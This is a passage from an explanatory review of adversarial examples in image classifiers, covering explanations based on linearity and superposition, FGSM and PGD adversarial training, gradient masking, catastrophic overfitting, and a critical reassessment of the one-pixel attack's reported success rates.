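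Sotoudeh and Thakur concluded that they had falsified the basic assumption of the linear explanation. But Goodfellow and colleagues had argued that networks are *nearly* linear, and a path can have many slight bends and still be almost straight. Sotoudeh and Thakur recognised this and ran a second test, comparing the gradient at the original picture with the gradient in each piece of the path, weighted by the piece's length. The average difference was more than 250%, which is hard to reconcile with a network that is nearly linear in every direction.

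Even so, the second test measures more than the attack requires. An attack needs the loss to keep rising along one line, and the gradient can change a great deal in other directions without affecting that. Suppose the gradient starts as (1, 0) and becomes (1, 2.5). It has changed by 250% of its original length, but FGSM steps only along the first input here, and the slope in that direction is still 1. Carlini and Wagner's straight-line scores, with correlations above 0.9, measure this narrower kind of linearity.

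A third finding by Sotoudeh and Thakur is harder to reconcile with the linearity explanation. The same change in input crossed up to five times fewer linear pieces in networks trained to withstand attacks. If excessive linearity made networks vulnerable, the robust ones should have been less linear, but by this count they were more linear.

Li, Fan and colleagues (2020), in *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples*, tried to vary linearity by training small MNIST networks with different amounts of weight decay, which keeps weights small. When they attacked the networks with FGSM, the accuracy curves crossed repeatedly, so they could not attribute the lost accuracy to linearity. The networks did differ clearly in confidence, and the researchers concluded that linearity is related to high confidence in wrong answers. However, shrinking the weights alone is a poor test of linearity, because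 a straight line with half the slope is still straight. Smaller weights produce smaller scores, and therefore lower confidence, whether or not the network has become less linear.

### One step on a random network

The proofs concern networks whose weights are random numbers. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, studied a network with d inputs and k units:

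f(x) = (1/√k) · (a₁ψ(w₁·x) + … + aₖψ(wₖ·x))

Each w is a random vector of d weights with length about 1, each a is +1 or −1 at random, and ψ is the unit's activation function, such as ReLU. The sign of f(x) gives the class. The input x has length √d, so its individual values are typically about 1.

- **The output is of order 1**, meaning that it stays around that size however large d is. Each w·x is about 1, so each unit contributes about 1. The k contributions have random signs, so their sum is about √k, and dividing by √k leaves about 1.
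- **The gradient has length of order 1.** It is a sum of k random vectors, each about 1 long or shorter, and the same cancellation applies.
- **The curvature is at most of order 1/√d**, apart from logarithmic factors. In a typical direction it is only about 1/d, because each w has a component of about 1/√d in that direction and the curvature depends on its square. The worst of all directions in d dimensions is about √d times as bad.

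For example, with 10,000 inputs, x has length 100. Suppose the output is 0.8 and the gradient has length 1. A step of length 1.2 against the gradient, or 1.2% of the length of x, should bring the output to −0.4. Curvature of about 1/100 can change this linear prediction by only about 0.007, so the output still changes sign. Unlike an FGSM step, this step follows the gradient itself and has a limited L2 length.

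In ReLU networks, curvature is undefined where a unit switches on or off, so Bubeck and colleagues bounded the change in the gradient directly. They also tested 100 random networks with 100 inputs each. When d and k both exceeded 50, a single step flipped the classification of every input they tried.

Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, extended the proof to ReLU networks with any fixed number of layers, provided that no layer is too narrow compared with the widest. The result does not extend to unlimited depth, because a sufficiently deep random network computes almost the same output for every input, so there is no nearby boundary to cross. Montanari and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, removed the upper limit on width and allowed a much broader class of units.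 They proved that the network is nearly linear only along the gradient, rather than in a whole neighbourhood of x.

### How the bends and the proofs fit together

A random ReLU network can bend hundreds of times within one of these steps and still be almost linear. It bends where a unit switches on or off, which happens when the step crosses that unit's dividing plane. For random weights, the chance of this is the angle between the old and new inputs divided by 180 degrees. With 150,528 input dimensions and a step of length 1, that is about 0.08%, so roughly 800 units would switch in a network with a million. But their contributions to the gradient have random signs and mostly cancel, so the gradient changes by only about 4%. The number of bends is therefore a poor measure of how straight the path is, and the first measurement by Sotoudeh and Thakur is compatible with the proofs.

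In their second measurement, the gradient barely changes in the random network but changes by more than 250% in the trained ones. Training evidently makes a network much less linear around a picture than it was at the start. A one-step attack can still work there if the slope does not fall much along the attack's path, but the proofs do not guarantee that it will.

Random networks also have no correct answers, so flipping the sign of the output shows only that the output is sensitive. The inputs are vulnerable because the gradient of a random network is nearly at right angles to any given input, the poorly aligned case from the geometry above. Training on real pictures could improve the alignment or make it worse. Bartlett and colleagues left open whether trained networks keep the nearly linear behaviour. Montanari and Wu mention a proof that covers trained two-layer networks, but only when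 the number of training examples is at most about √d, which for MNIST is 28 pictures.

### Predictive features that people ignore

If linearity alone does not decide which networks are vulnerable, something about the data or about what the network has learned must help to do so. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues proposed in 2019 that adversarial examples come from features that are useful but fragile. Barati, Safabakhsh and Rahmati (2021), in *Towards Explaining Adversarial Examples Phenomenon in Artificial Neural Networks*, summarise the definition. Let y be the correct label, +1 or −1, and let f(x) be a number computed from the picture. The feature is predictive if y · f(x) is positive on average. It is non-robust if an adversarial perturbation Δ(x) makes it less useful:

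average of y · f(x) > average of y · f(x + Δ(x))

A faint texture that usually appears with cats would be one example. People ignore it, but training a network only for accuracy rewards using it.

Ilyas and colleagues' most striking evidence came from training a new network only on pictures that looked mislabelled to people. They altered each picture slightly until an already trained network assigned it to a chosen class, then labelled it with that class. A picture that still looked like a dog, for example, could be labelled "cat". The new network learned to classify ordinary, unaltered pictures correctly. It could not have learned this from meaningless noise, so the alterations must contain patterns that also occur in real pictures of the chosen class. Ilyas and colleagues also removed the fragile features from training pictures, which, according to Barati and colleagues, made the resulting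 networks less vulnerable but somewhat less accurate.

This account explains transfer without assuming that networks are linear, since two networks trained on similar pictures can learn the same fragile features. It also explains how the rescaled MNIST classifier could be both more accurate and more steeply tilted. A direction in which pictures hardly vary can still help tell them apart, but a classifier that relies on it has a boundary close to the data.

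Both explanations can be true. Montanari and Wu point out that fragile features do not by themselves rule out approximate linearity. A linear classifier can add up many faint but predictive patterns, and an attacker can reverse all of them at once. The 2014 argument is about how the patterns add up, and the 2019 argument is about why training gives them any weight.

### Interference between stored features

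Two more recent papers look for the cause in how networks store what they have learned. A layer with 100 units has only 100 directions at right angles to one another, but it can represent more than 100 features if their directions overlap slightly. Researchers call this superposition. The cost is interference. If feature i has strength aᵢ and direction vᵢ of length 1, then reading off feature j gives

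aⱼ + the sum, over every other feature i, of aᵢ · (vⱼ·vᵢ)

Ordinary pictures activate few features at a time, so the second part stays small, but an attacker can activate many features slightly. If a hundred features each overlap with feature j by 0.1, raising each of them by 0.05 adds 0.5 to the reading of feature j. This is the same arithmetic as in FGSM, applied to features instead of pixels.

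Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the idea in small models that compress 100 features into 20 units and then reconstruct them. These models store more features when each feature is active less often, so Gorton and Lewis trained 30 models that varied in how often features were active. Vulnerability to attack rose with superposition, except for a dip where the models stored features in pairs pointing in opposite directions. Conversely, training the models on attacked inputs reduced superposition, and ordinary models had about twice as much interference on average as models trained this way.

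Gorton and Lewis could not control superposition in a real network or measure it directly, so they compared versions of ResNet18, an ImageNet network, that other researchers had trained to withstand attacks of different sizes. They trained sparse autoencoders, which try to rebuild a layer's activity from a small number of active features. The more robust the network, the more accurate the reconstruction, and they took this as a sign of less superposition. That interpretation is plausible, but the result does not show that superposition caused the vulnerability, because a network that has stopped using fragile features also has fewer features to store.

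They also counted how many features were active in the last group of layers. The average was 126 for ordinary pictures and 351 under an attack that takes many small gradient steps, which fits the idea that attackers exploit many features at once. The average was only 128 under FGSM, the one-step attack on which the linear explanation is based, so the evidence is weakest for that attack.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, designed a task in which the correct answer is always computable. Each input contains numbers that count as evidence for different classes, and the correct class is the one with the largest total. After any perturbation, they could recalculate the totals and check whether the correct class had changed. Their network was entirely linear and passed the input through a narrow middle layer.

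When the middle layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, 1,000 attack attempts produced no adversarial examples. When it had fewer, the classes had to share directions and attacks succeeded. The network was linear in both cases, so linearity cannot account for the difference. This comparison is more informative than the reported close match between the attacks and the theoretically best perturbations (cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97), because a gradient attack on a linear network should find something close to the best direction anyway.

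Their transfer results bear on another part of the 2014 explanation, in which Goodfellow and colleagues attributed transfer to networks resembling the same linear classifier. They trained the same network repeatedly from different random starting points and tried attacks made for one copy on another. When the inputs were independent of one another, only 5% of the attacks transferred. This rose to 33% when inputs were active in pairs and to 98% when a single pattern of correlations linked all the classes. The networks were all linear and had learned the same task, yet they shared weaknesses only when the structure of the data forced them into similar arrangements.

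The evidence from image classifiers is more mixed. Stevinson and colleagues inserted a narrow layer just before the output of a vision transformer, a common type of image network, and trained it on CIFAR-10. They used the overlaps between classes to predict how an attack would affect the scores of classes other than the original and the target. When the layer had two dimensions for the ten classes, the predicted and actual effects had a correlation of 0.89, but the network classified only 58.7% of ordinary pictures correctly. With ten dimensions, accuracy rose to 89.3% and the correlation fell to 0.16, so the overlaps explained much less in the more accurate network. Strong weight decay produced correlations of up to 0.79 without any inserted layer, so the effect does not depend on an artificial bottleneck.

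### Which parts of the 2014 explanation survive

Goodfellow and colleagues were right that adversarial examples do not require extreme non-linearity, because linear classifiers can have them too, including nearly invisible ones. Their explanation for why the examples are so easy to find has also held up fairly well. If the loss keeps rising along the gradient, one step in that direction is enough to produce an adversarial example. The proofs for random networks make this precise.

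Linearity and many dimensions are not always sufficient to produce adversarial examples. The score must also be small compared with the combined effect of many tiny changes. Random networks with many inputs meet this condition almost automatically. The half-noise classifier does not, and neither does Stevinson and colleagues' linear network when each class has its own dimension.

Nobody has shown that linearity is the main cause of adversarial examples in trained networks, and robust networks have fewer bends, which is evidence against it. A linear function can still be safe if its slope is small enough in the directions an attacker can use. Linearity explains how an attacker can reach a nearby boundary, but not why training puts the boundary so close. Tilting describes that closeness, while fragile features and superposition are possible causes. Stevinson and colleagues present superposition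 as sufficient but not necessary, and Gorton and Lewis say they do not yet know how much it contributes in a real network.

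## What one-step attacks taught about training and testing defences

Adversarial training means training a network on attacked pictures with their correct labels. FGSM needs only one extra gradient per picture, so adversarial training with it takes about twice as much computation as ordinary training, far less than with the 2013 search. At first, this training produced networks that resisted FGSM but few other attacks, and researchers took several years to work out why.

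### Half clean, half attacked

In 2014 Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks to minimise

½ · loss(x) + ½ · loss(x + ε · sign(gradient))

The training loss averages the ordinary loss on a picture and the loss on the FGSM version of the same picture, with the same correct label. FGSM uses the gradient at the network's current weights, so the attacked pictures change as the network does. The equal weighting was a first guess, and it worked well enough that no other weighting was tried.

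On MNIST, with ε at 0.25, adversarial training reduced a maxout network's error on FGSM images from 89.4% to 17.9%. When the network was wrong, its average confidence was still 81.4%.

Error on clean digits also fell, from 0.94% to 0.84%, but that is ten fewer mistakes in 10,000 pictures and could be chance. A larger network, with 1,600 units per layer instead of 240, gives stronger evidence. Its error was 1.14% under ordinary training, when it overfitted slightly, and averaged 0.782% over five runs with adversarial training.

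Goodfellow and colleagues also trained networks on random noise with the same limit, to check whether any disturbance of the pictures would have helped as much. When they added or subtracted ε at random at each pixel, the error on FGSM pictures was still 86.2%. When they drew each change uniformly from between −ε and ε, it was 90.4%. Random changes mostly cancel, as the comparison of aligned and random signs showed, and about half the time the remainder moves the score in the harmless direction. Training on noise therefore almost never includes a picture as difficult as the ones an attacker would choose.

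Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, got the same result on ImageNet. Under FGSM with a limit of 16 brightness steps, a network trained on random signs classified 32.7% of images correctly, compared with 36.7% for an undefended network.

### Label leaking

Kurakin and colleagues also trained Inception v3, a large ImageNet network, on FGSM pictures. The trained network labelled 76.6% of clean pictures correctly and 86.2% to 88.7% of attacked ones, depending on ε, so the attack was making the pictures easier for it to classify.

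They attributed this to FGSM's use of the correct label to compute the gradient, which makes the added pattern depend on that label. The pattern is also simple and predictable, so a network that sees it throughout training can learn to infer the label from it. They called this label leaking. It disappeared when they used a one-step attack that ignores the correct label and steps towards the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability. Accuracy was then 72.0% to 73.4% on attacked pictures, compared with 77.3% on clean ones. They also found label leaking in the 2014 MNIST network, but on at most 79 of the 10,000 test digits, too few for anyone to have noticed.

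*Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) disputes part of this, reporting the same effect in attacks that don't use the correct label. In networks trained on one-step attacks, the gradients at the original and attacked pictures were slightly negatively correlated for some small values of ε, so a step meant to raise the loss could lower it. On this account, leaking is a natural result of one-step training, and hiding the label from the attack does not reliably prevent it.

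The least-likely-class version defended well against the one-step attack but barely against a many-step one. At a limit of 16 brightness steps, it raised accuracy under the one-step attack from 29.5% to 73.9%, while accuracy on clean pictures fell by less than one point. But when Kurakin and colleagues repeated the step many times within the same limit, the trained network classified only 1.5% of pictures correctly, compared with 0.7% for the undefended one. They were somewhat reassured that many-step attacks transferred poorly between networks, which should make them less useful to an attacker without access to the model.

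### Gradient masking

Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, found that the same defended network was weaker than this suggested. One-step training rewards a network for having a low loss on the pictures the one-step attack produces. The loss can be low because no small change does much harm, or because harmful changes exist but the gradient at the original picture no longer points towards them, which is called gradient masking.

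Suppose brightening one pixel by eight steps would raise the loss a great deal, but the loss dips slightly over the first step. FGSM uses only the gradient at the original picture, where brightening lowers the loss, so it darkens the pixel. An attacker who first moves the pixel just past the dip will find that further brightening raises the loss.

Tramèr and colleagues used this idea to build a new attack that takes a random step of half the permitted size, then one gradient step of the other half.

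| Attack (limit of 16 brightness steps) | Error of ordinary Inception v3 | Error after one-step training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0% | 22.0% |
| One step, using the network's own gradient | 69.6% | 26.6% |
| One step, using the gradient of Inception v4 | 43.8% | 36.3% |
| Two gradient steps | 86.3% | 58.3% |
| Random half-step, then one gradient step | 80.0% | 64.8% |

Attacks on the ordinary network work far better when they use its own gradient than when they use another network's. The opposite is true for the trained network, even though an attacker with full access should never do worse than one without it. In the last two rows, a random first step did more damage to the trained network than a step along its own gradient, which is even stranger.

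Near the pictures, the trained network's gradient was on average longer than the ordinary network's (0.17 against 0.10), so its loss was not flat there either, but the gradient pointed in directions less useful for attacks. Attacks computed from the trained network were also weaker against other networks, so it had not simply memorised what FGSM patterns look like. There was a hint of this in 2014, when examples made on an undefended network caused slightly more errors in the adversarially trained one (19.6%) than examples made on the trained network itself (17.9%).

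Tramèr and colleagues' remedy was to generate some of the attacked training pictures using other, fixed networks, whose gradients the network being trained cannot influence. This reduced the worst error under transferred attacks from 40.8% to about 34%. It did not protect the network from many-step attacks by an attacker with full access to it.

### Training against many small steps

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, started from what a defence ought to achieve. They wanted weights that minimise

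average over pictures of [ the largest loss that any permitted perturbation can cause ]

This is a min-max problem, with an attacker maximising inside and training minimising outside. FGSM is a rough, one-step answer to the inner part. Mądry and colleagues replaced it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which works as follows:

1. Start from the original picture or from a random point within the limit ε.
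2. Compute the gradient at the current point and move every pixel by a small step α in the direction that raises the loss.
3. If any pixel is now more than ε from its original value, move it back to the limit. This is the projection.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times.
5. Update the weights to lower the loss on the resulting picture, then go on to the next one.

The first four steps on their own are an attack, which testers usually run from several random starts, keeping the worst result.

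If the inner maximum is small for a picture, no permitted change can produce a high loss, whatever method the attacker uses. But PGD finds only a local maximum, and there might be a much higher one elsewhere. Mądry and colleagues checked for this by running PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of five pictures. The runs ended in many different places but at very similar losses, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that a network that resists PGD would resist any attack that uses only gradients. The experiment is good evidence for this when the changes to pixels are small, though not a proof, and it does not carry over to rotations, where gradient search often fails.

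"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" reports that its best MNIST network kept more than 89% accuracy against the strongest attacks it tested. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 87% on clean pictures and about 46% under attacks that could change each pixel by up to eight brightness steps. The paper also found that a network needs to be considerably larger to resist attack than to classify clean pictures well.

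### Catastrophic overfitting

A seven-step attack needs seven extra gradients for every training picture, and training the CIFAR-10 network took about 80 hours. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, returned to one-step training and changed only the starting point of each FGSM step, which they chose at random within the limit. They then tested the networks with a 50-step PGD attack from ten random starts.

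| Training on CIFAR-10 (limit of 8 brightness steps) | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the original picture | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12 |
| FGSM from a random start, step of 8 | 85.32% | 44.01% | 12 |
| FGSM from a random start, step of 10 | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12 |
| FGSM from a random start, step of 16 | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12 |
| PGD with seven steps | 82.46% | 50.69% | 69 |

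Wong and colleagues' low-compute method matched the 2017 figure for PGD training, and they described the two as equally effective. But PGD training with the same engineering shortcuts did almost five points better.

The two zeros are examples of what they named catastrophic overfitting. Partway through training, accuracy under many-step attacks collapses while clean accuracy stays high, so someone tracking only clean accuracy would miss the failure. Gradient masking accompanies the collapse. *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training* (2020) reports that one-step and many-step attacks raise the loss by similar amounts early in FGSM training, but the many-step attack later raises it far more.

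Random starts seem to help because they make the final change shorter on average, and a straight-line approximation is more accurate over a shorter distance, according to *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020). The table fits this explanation well. With a step of 8, the final change is typically about 82% as long as a plain FGSM change. With a step of 16, every pixel ends up at the limit wherever it started, so the change is as long as it would be without the random start, and the collapse returns.

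A random start is not essential, however. In *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020), plain FGSM training also produced a robust network when a few batches of PGD training followed each collapse. Nor is it sufficient at larger limits. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) gives these accuracies for CIFAR-10 networks under a stronger set of attacks:

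| Limit in brightness steps | Plain FGSM training | FGSM training with random starts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 74.72% | 71.47% |
| 4 | 61.58% | 54.85% |
| 8 | 0.00% | 35.77% |
| 10 | 0.00% | 0.00% |

The 2014 method works when pixels can change by at most four brightness steps, and it does better than the version with random starts. It fails when the limit is large enough that the loss is no longer close to linear within it.

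### What a failed attack proves

A successful attack proves that the network gives a wrong answer somewhere within the limit, but such answers may still exist when an attack fails. Accuracy under FGSM is therefore only an upper bound on accuracy under the worst permitted change. The bound can be useless, as it was for the network that got 73.9% under a one-step attack and 1.5% under a many-step attack.

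FGSM relies on the loss being nearly linear, which made it a good tool for explanation but a poor measure of security. When it failed against a defended network, the network might have been safe, or the loss might only have become less linear. Training on the attack makes the second outcome more likely, because it rewards anything that causes the attack to fail.

Stronger attacks later defeated other kinds of defence too. Wong and colleagues list several, and cite Athalye, Carlini and Wagner's *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) as one of the papers that began to defeat them "en masse". PGD training was the main defence that stronger attacks did not defeat.

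Testing has since become more standardised. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) summarises a 2019 checklist for evaluators, which calls for designing attacks for the particular defence, using several kinds of attack, and checking that each has run for long enough. AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein introduced in 2020, automates part of this. It combines four attacks: two improved versions of PGD, one that searches for the nearest boundary, and a random search that uses no gradients, so masking them does not stop it. Its settings are fixed, so a defender cannot weaken it by choosing them badly. According to *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard of defended image classifiers, AutoAttack found lower robustness than the original papers had reported in almost every case. PGD alone can also overestimate a network's robustness. One of the newer one-step training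 methods in the 2025 comparison scored 51.31% under 50-step PGD and 42.43% under AutoAttack.

### Robustness to small changes in 2025 and 2026

Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared the networks on that leaderboard with undefended ones. These are the figures for the most robust network in each category under AutoAttack (CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes):

| Dataset and limit | Accuracy under attack | Clean accuracy | Best undefended network, clean |
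|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8 brightness steps | 75.28% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100, 8 brightness steps | 44.78% | 75.13% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet, 4 brightness steps | 62.12% | 78.80% | 91.0% |

The CIFAR-10 figure was about 46% in 2017, under a weaker test, so adversarial training has improved a good deal. Yet changes that a person would hardly notice still defeat the best network on about a quarter of CIFAR-10 pictures. On ImageNet, defended networks were also less accurate on clean pictures than undefended networks of the same design, by 8.5 points on average.

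The newest network on the leaderboard dates from 2024, but work on adversarial training has continued. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) reports further gains from using image-generating models to make up to 50 million synthetic training pictures for CIFAR-10. Perfect accuracy may not be a sensible target. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) describes a study in which the trend in CIFAR-10 accuracy levels off near 90% as networks and datasets grow, partly because some of the altered pictures fool people too.

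*Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes robustness to small, bounded changes as "largely unsolved" after a decade of research. It also calls this a toy problem, since resisting such changes is necessary but not sufficient for a robust classifier.

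## The one-pixel attack

FGSM and PGD can change every value in a picture, but only slightly. Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017), in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, tried the opposite. They changed a single pixel by as much as they liked and left the rest of the picture alone, which amounts to a limit on the L0 norm. A colour pixel has three values, so its L0 size is strictly 3, but researchers who study these attacks usually count pixels. (Moving a whole picture by one pixel is a different matter, because it alters almost every value.)

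Su and colleagues report a success rate of about 68% in the abstract of their paper, last revised in 2019. But the average success rate was about 30% on ordinary pictures that the networks had labelled correctly.

### Single pixels before 2017

Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan (2016), in *Simple Black-Box Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Networks*, had already asked whether changing one pixel could make a network mislabel a picture, and they called such a pixel critical. Their first attack picks a pixel at random, sets each of its values to p or −p (keeping the original sign), and checks whether the label changes. It needs only the network's label, not its probabilities. They ran it on 1,000 test pictures from each of several datasets and counted only pictures the network had originally labelled correctly.

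On CIFAR-10, with p at 100, almost 80% of the tested pixels were critical. However, 100 is far outside the range of valid values, so no real picture could contain such a pixel. Much smaller changes sometimes worked too. With p at 1, changing one pixel made the classifier label an automobile as a truck and, in another picture, a cat as a dog. Critical pixels were rarer in larger pictures, and on ImageNet the attack changed 50 pixels at a time.

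Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan designed a second attack that keeps every pixel value valid. It changes several pixels, which it chooses using the network's probability for the correct class. It succeeded on about 98% of CIFAR-10 pictures by changing about 30 of the 1,024 pixels, according to a comparison by Su and colleagues.

Su and colleagues credited the 2016 paper with the only earlier mention of changing a label with one pixel. They were wrong to write that it had no quantitative results, since it plots the share of critical pixels and the share of pictures that have at least one. Their own contribution was to search for a single pixel that changes the label with an ordinary colour.

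### Evolving a pixel

A CIFAR-10 picture has 1,024 positions, and each can take about 16.8 million colours, so there are some 17 billion possible one-pixel changes. Su and colleagues searched them by differential evolution, a method that improves a population of candidate solutions by repeatedly combining them and keeping the better ones. Each candidate is a list of five numbers: two for the pixel's position and three for its red, green and blue values. To push a picture towards a chosen wrong label, the attack works as follows:

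1. Create 400 candidates with random positions and colours.
2. Apply each candidate to a separate copy of the picture and record the probability that the network gives to the wrong label.
3. Make 400 new candidates, called children, each by combining three randomly chosen members of the population.
4. Compare each child with one existing candidate, its parent, and keep whichever gives the wrong label the higher probability.
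5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for up to 100 rounds, stopping early if the probability exceeds 50%.

The standard rule for making a child from candidates a, b and c is

child = a + 0.5 · (b − c)

If their red values are 200, 220 and 180, the child's red value is 200 + 0.5 · (220 − 180), or 220. As the candidates gather around a promising pixel, the differences between them shrink, so the search takes smaller steps. Su and colleagues' paper has a plus sign in place of the minus, which is probably a misprint. With a plus sign, the child's red value would be 400, above the maximum of 255, and the steps would not shrink as the candidates converged.

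The attack needs the network's probabilities but no gradient, so it can also work on models that have no usable gradient. But it needs many more queries than FGSM, which needs one gradient. On the three CIFAR-10 networks, Su and colleagues needed between 12,400 and 20,000 evaluations on average to produce an adversarial picture.

The one-pixel attack also used a very plain form of differential evolution. *Attacking Convolutional Neural Network using Differential Evolution* (2018) points out that this form has no crossover (mixing numbers from a parent into its child) and no penalty for large changes of colour. That paper compares other variants on attacks that change a few pixels instead of one.

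### What the success rates measured

Su and colleagues tested three networks trained on CIFAR-10, called AllConv, Network in Network (NiN) and VGG16. These are the results when any wrong label counted as a success:

| Pictures and method | AllConv | NiN | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaggle set, differential evolution | 68.71% | 72.85% | 63.53% |
| Kaggle set, random search | 49.70% | 41.72% | 15.57% |
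| Original test set, differential evolution | 22.60% | 35.20% | 31.40% |

The headline figure is the average of the first row. The pictures for that row come from a set of 300,000 that Kaggle, a site for machine-learning competitions, distributes for a CIFAR-10 contest. Dive into Deep Learning's *Image Classification (CIFAR-10) on Kaggle* explains that Kaggle scores entries on only 10,000 of them and includes the other 290,000 to make it hard to cheat by labelling pictures by hand. A random sample of 500, the size that Su and colleagues used, would contain about 17 scored pictures. Su and colleagues noticed rotation, clipping, blurring and a few random bad pixels in the set, so they considered it more realistic.

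They also treated each network's own prediction as the correct label, so the sample included pictures the network had already misclassified. The attack could therefore succeed by changing one wrong label to another, or even to the right one.

These pictures probably explain only part of the gap between the first and last rows. AllConv labelled 86.94% of unattacked test pictures correctly. If it was as accurate on the Kaggle sample, and the attack succeeded on every picture it had got wrong, the attack must still have succeeded on 64% of the rest. Perhaps AllConv made far more mistakes on the altered pictures than an accuracy of 86.94% would imply, or was less sure of its correct answers.

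For the last row, Su and colleagues used 500 pictures from the original test set and kept only those the network labelled correctly. They also modified two of the networks slightly, so the comparison is not exact. Still, random search succeeded more often against AllConv and NiN on the Kaggle pictures than differential evolution did on the original ones, so the choice of pictures mattered more than the search method for those two networks.

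Su and colleagues give conflicting figures in their comparison of the two search methods. They describe the random search as 100 tries per picture, but they also write that both methods used 80,000 evaluations. If random search had only 100 tries, part of its disadvantage came from having fewer tries.

The ImageNet test used 150 randomly chosen pictures to attack AlexNet. The reported success rate was 16.04%, with an average confidence of 22.91% in the wrong label. AlexNet labelled only 57.26% of unattacked pictures correctly, so the sample may well have included some that it already got wrong. The success rate also doesn't correspond to a whole number of pictures, since 16.04% of 150 is 24.06. The Kaggle percentages don't correspond to whole numbers out of 500 either, so the real sample sizes may have been different. The rates on the original CIFAR-10 pictures do fit the stated sample.

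Su and colleagues also compared their attack with earlier ones on the original pictures. They concluded that one pixel was enough for "most of the natural images", but the success rates in that comparison were 35.20% for NiN and 31.40% for VGG16.

### How the early figures stayed in circulation

An early version of the paper reported success on 70.97% of pictures, with an average confidence of 97.47%. Akhtar and Mian repeated both figures in their 2018 survey. Another survey, *Adversarial Examples* (2017), also repeated them and presented them as results on CIFAR-10.

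In the final version, the average success rate is 68.36% on the Kaggle set, with an average confidence of 73.22%. On the original, correctly labelled pictures, the averages are 29.7% for success and 56.7% for confidence. The success rate in the early surveys is more than twice the rate on the original pictures, and the confidence is about 40 points higher.

Some later surveys are more careful. *A Review of Adversarial Attacks in Computer Vision* (2023) gives the Kaggle and original success rates separately. But Morshed, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *A Comprehensive Review of One-Pixel Attack*, still cite success rates of up to 68% on CIFAR-10. They also write that changing one pixel can "reliably" cause high-confidence errors, even though the attack fails on 70% of correctly labelled pictures.

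### One large change and many small ones

Su and colleagues suggested that their results challenge the 2014 explanation, in which small changes to many values add up. Changing one pixel was enough to alter the classification of a considerable number of pictures, so they argued that accumulation might not be necessary to explain why networks are sensitive to small perturbations.

Whether a one-pixel change is small depends on the norm. In the Kaggle experiment, the average change against AllConv was 123 brightness levels in each of the pixel's three channels. The table compares this with changing all 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 picture by 8 levels, the usual L-infinity limit in tests of defences:

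| Norm | One pixel, 123 levels per channel | Every value, 8 levels |
|---|---|---|
| L0 (values) | 3 | 3,072 |
| L1 | 369 | 24,576 |
| L2 | about 213 | about 443 |
| L-infinity | 123 | 8 |

The one-pixel attack's total change is 67 times smaller, but its largest single change is 15 times bigger, almost half the range from black to white. The 2014 argument is about changes that are each too small to matter alone, so an attack that makes one large change does not test it.

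A purely linear classifier can also fail under a one-pixel attack. The attacker can choose a pixel with large weights and push its values as far as they will go. If the top class's lead over the next class is small enough, the label flips. Su and colleagues showed that some adversarial examples do not need thousands of tiny changes, but this is compatible with the linear explanation.

Their results give accumulation some support. On CIFAR-10, FGSM changed every pixel and fooled NiN on 93.67% of pictures, compared with 35.20% for the one-pixel attack. On ImageNet, where AlexNet receives much larger pictures of 51,529 pixels, the one-pixel attack's success rate was lower still. Accumulation predicts this drop, since a single pixel contributes less to a sum with more terms. But the ImageNet test is weak evidence, because Su and colleagues gave the search no more evaluations than on CIFAR-10,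 although it had 50 times as many positions to cover.

### Steep slopes and nearby boundaries

A one-pixel attack succeeds when it changes the scores by more than the correct class's lead. This can happen because the network is extremely sensitive to that pixel, or because the lead was already small. Extreme sensitivity would be a striking fact about networks, while a small lead would mostly show that some pictures are hard to classify.

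Several results suggest that many of the pictures were already close to a boundary. Random search succeeded on nearly half of the Kaggle pictures for AllConv. The success rate dropped sharply on the original pictures, which the networks classified more accurately and with more confidence. Su and colleagues considered this a likely reason for the drop. The attack also mostly confused similar classes, often making the networks label cats as dogs but hardly ever as automobiles. For most pairs of classes, it succeeded about as often in one direction as in the other, as one would expect if pictures from both classes lie close to a shared boundary.

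But some cases are hard to explain without a very steep response. For one picture of a dog, Su and colleagues found nine one-pixel changes that each made AllConv give a different wrong label with nearly 100% confidence. A picture that was only near several boundaries would not produce such confident mistakes. Su and colleagues describe such cases as rare. One could find out how common steep responses are by comparing the attack's success on pictures that began with different leads.

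Vargas and Su (2019), in *Understanding the One-pixel Attack*, tested how much the pixel's position matters. They attacked 5,000 CIFAR-10 pictures and counted successes only on pictures that the classifier had originally labelled correctly. They then applied each successful colour change to a different pixel of the original picture, once to a neighbouring pixel and once to a random one.

| | LeNet | ResNet |
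|---|---|---|
| Success of the original attack | 59% | 33% |
| Success of the same change on an adjacent pixel | 33.1% | 31.3% |
| Success of the same change on a random pixel | 4.9% | 3.1% |

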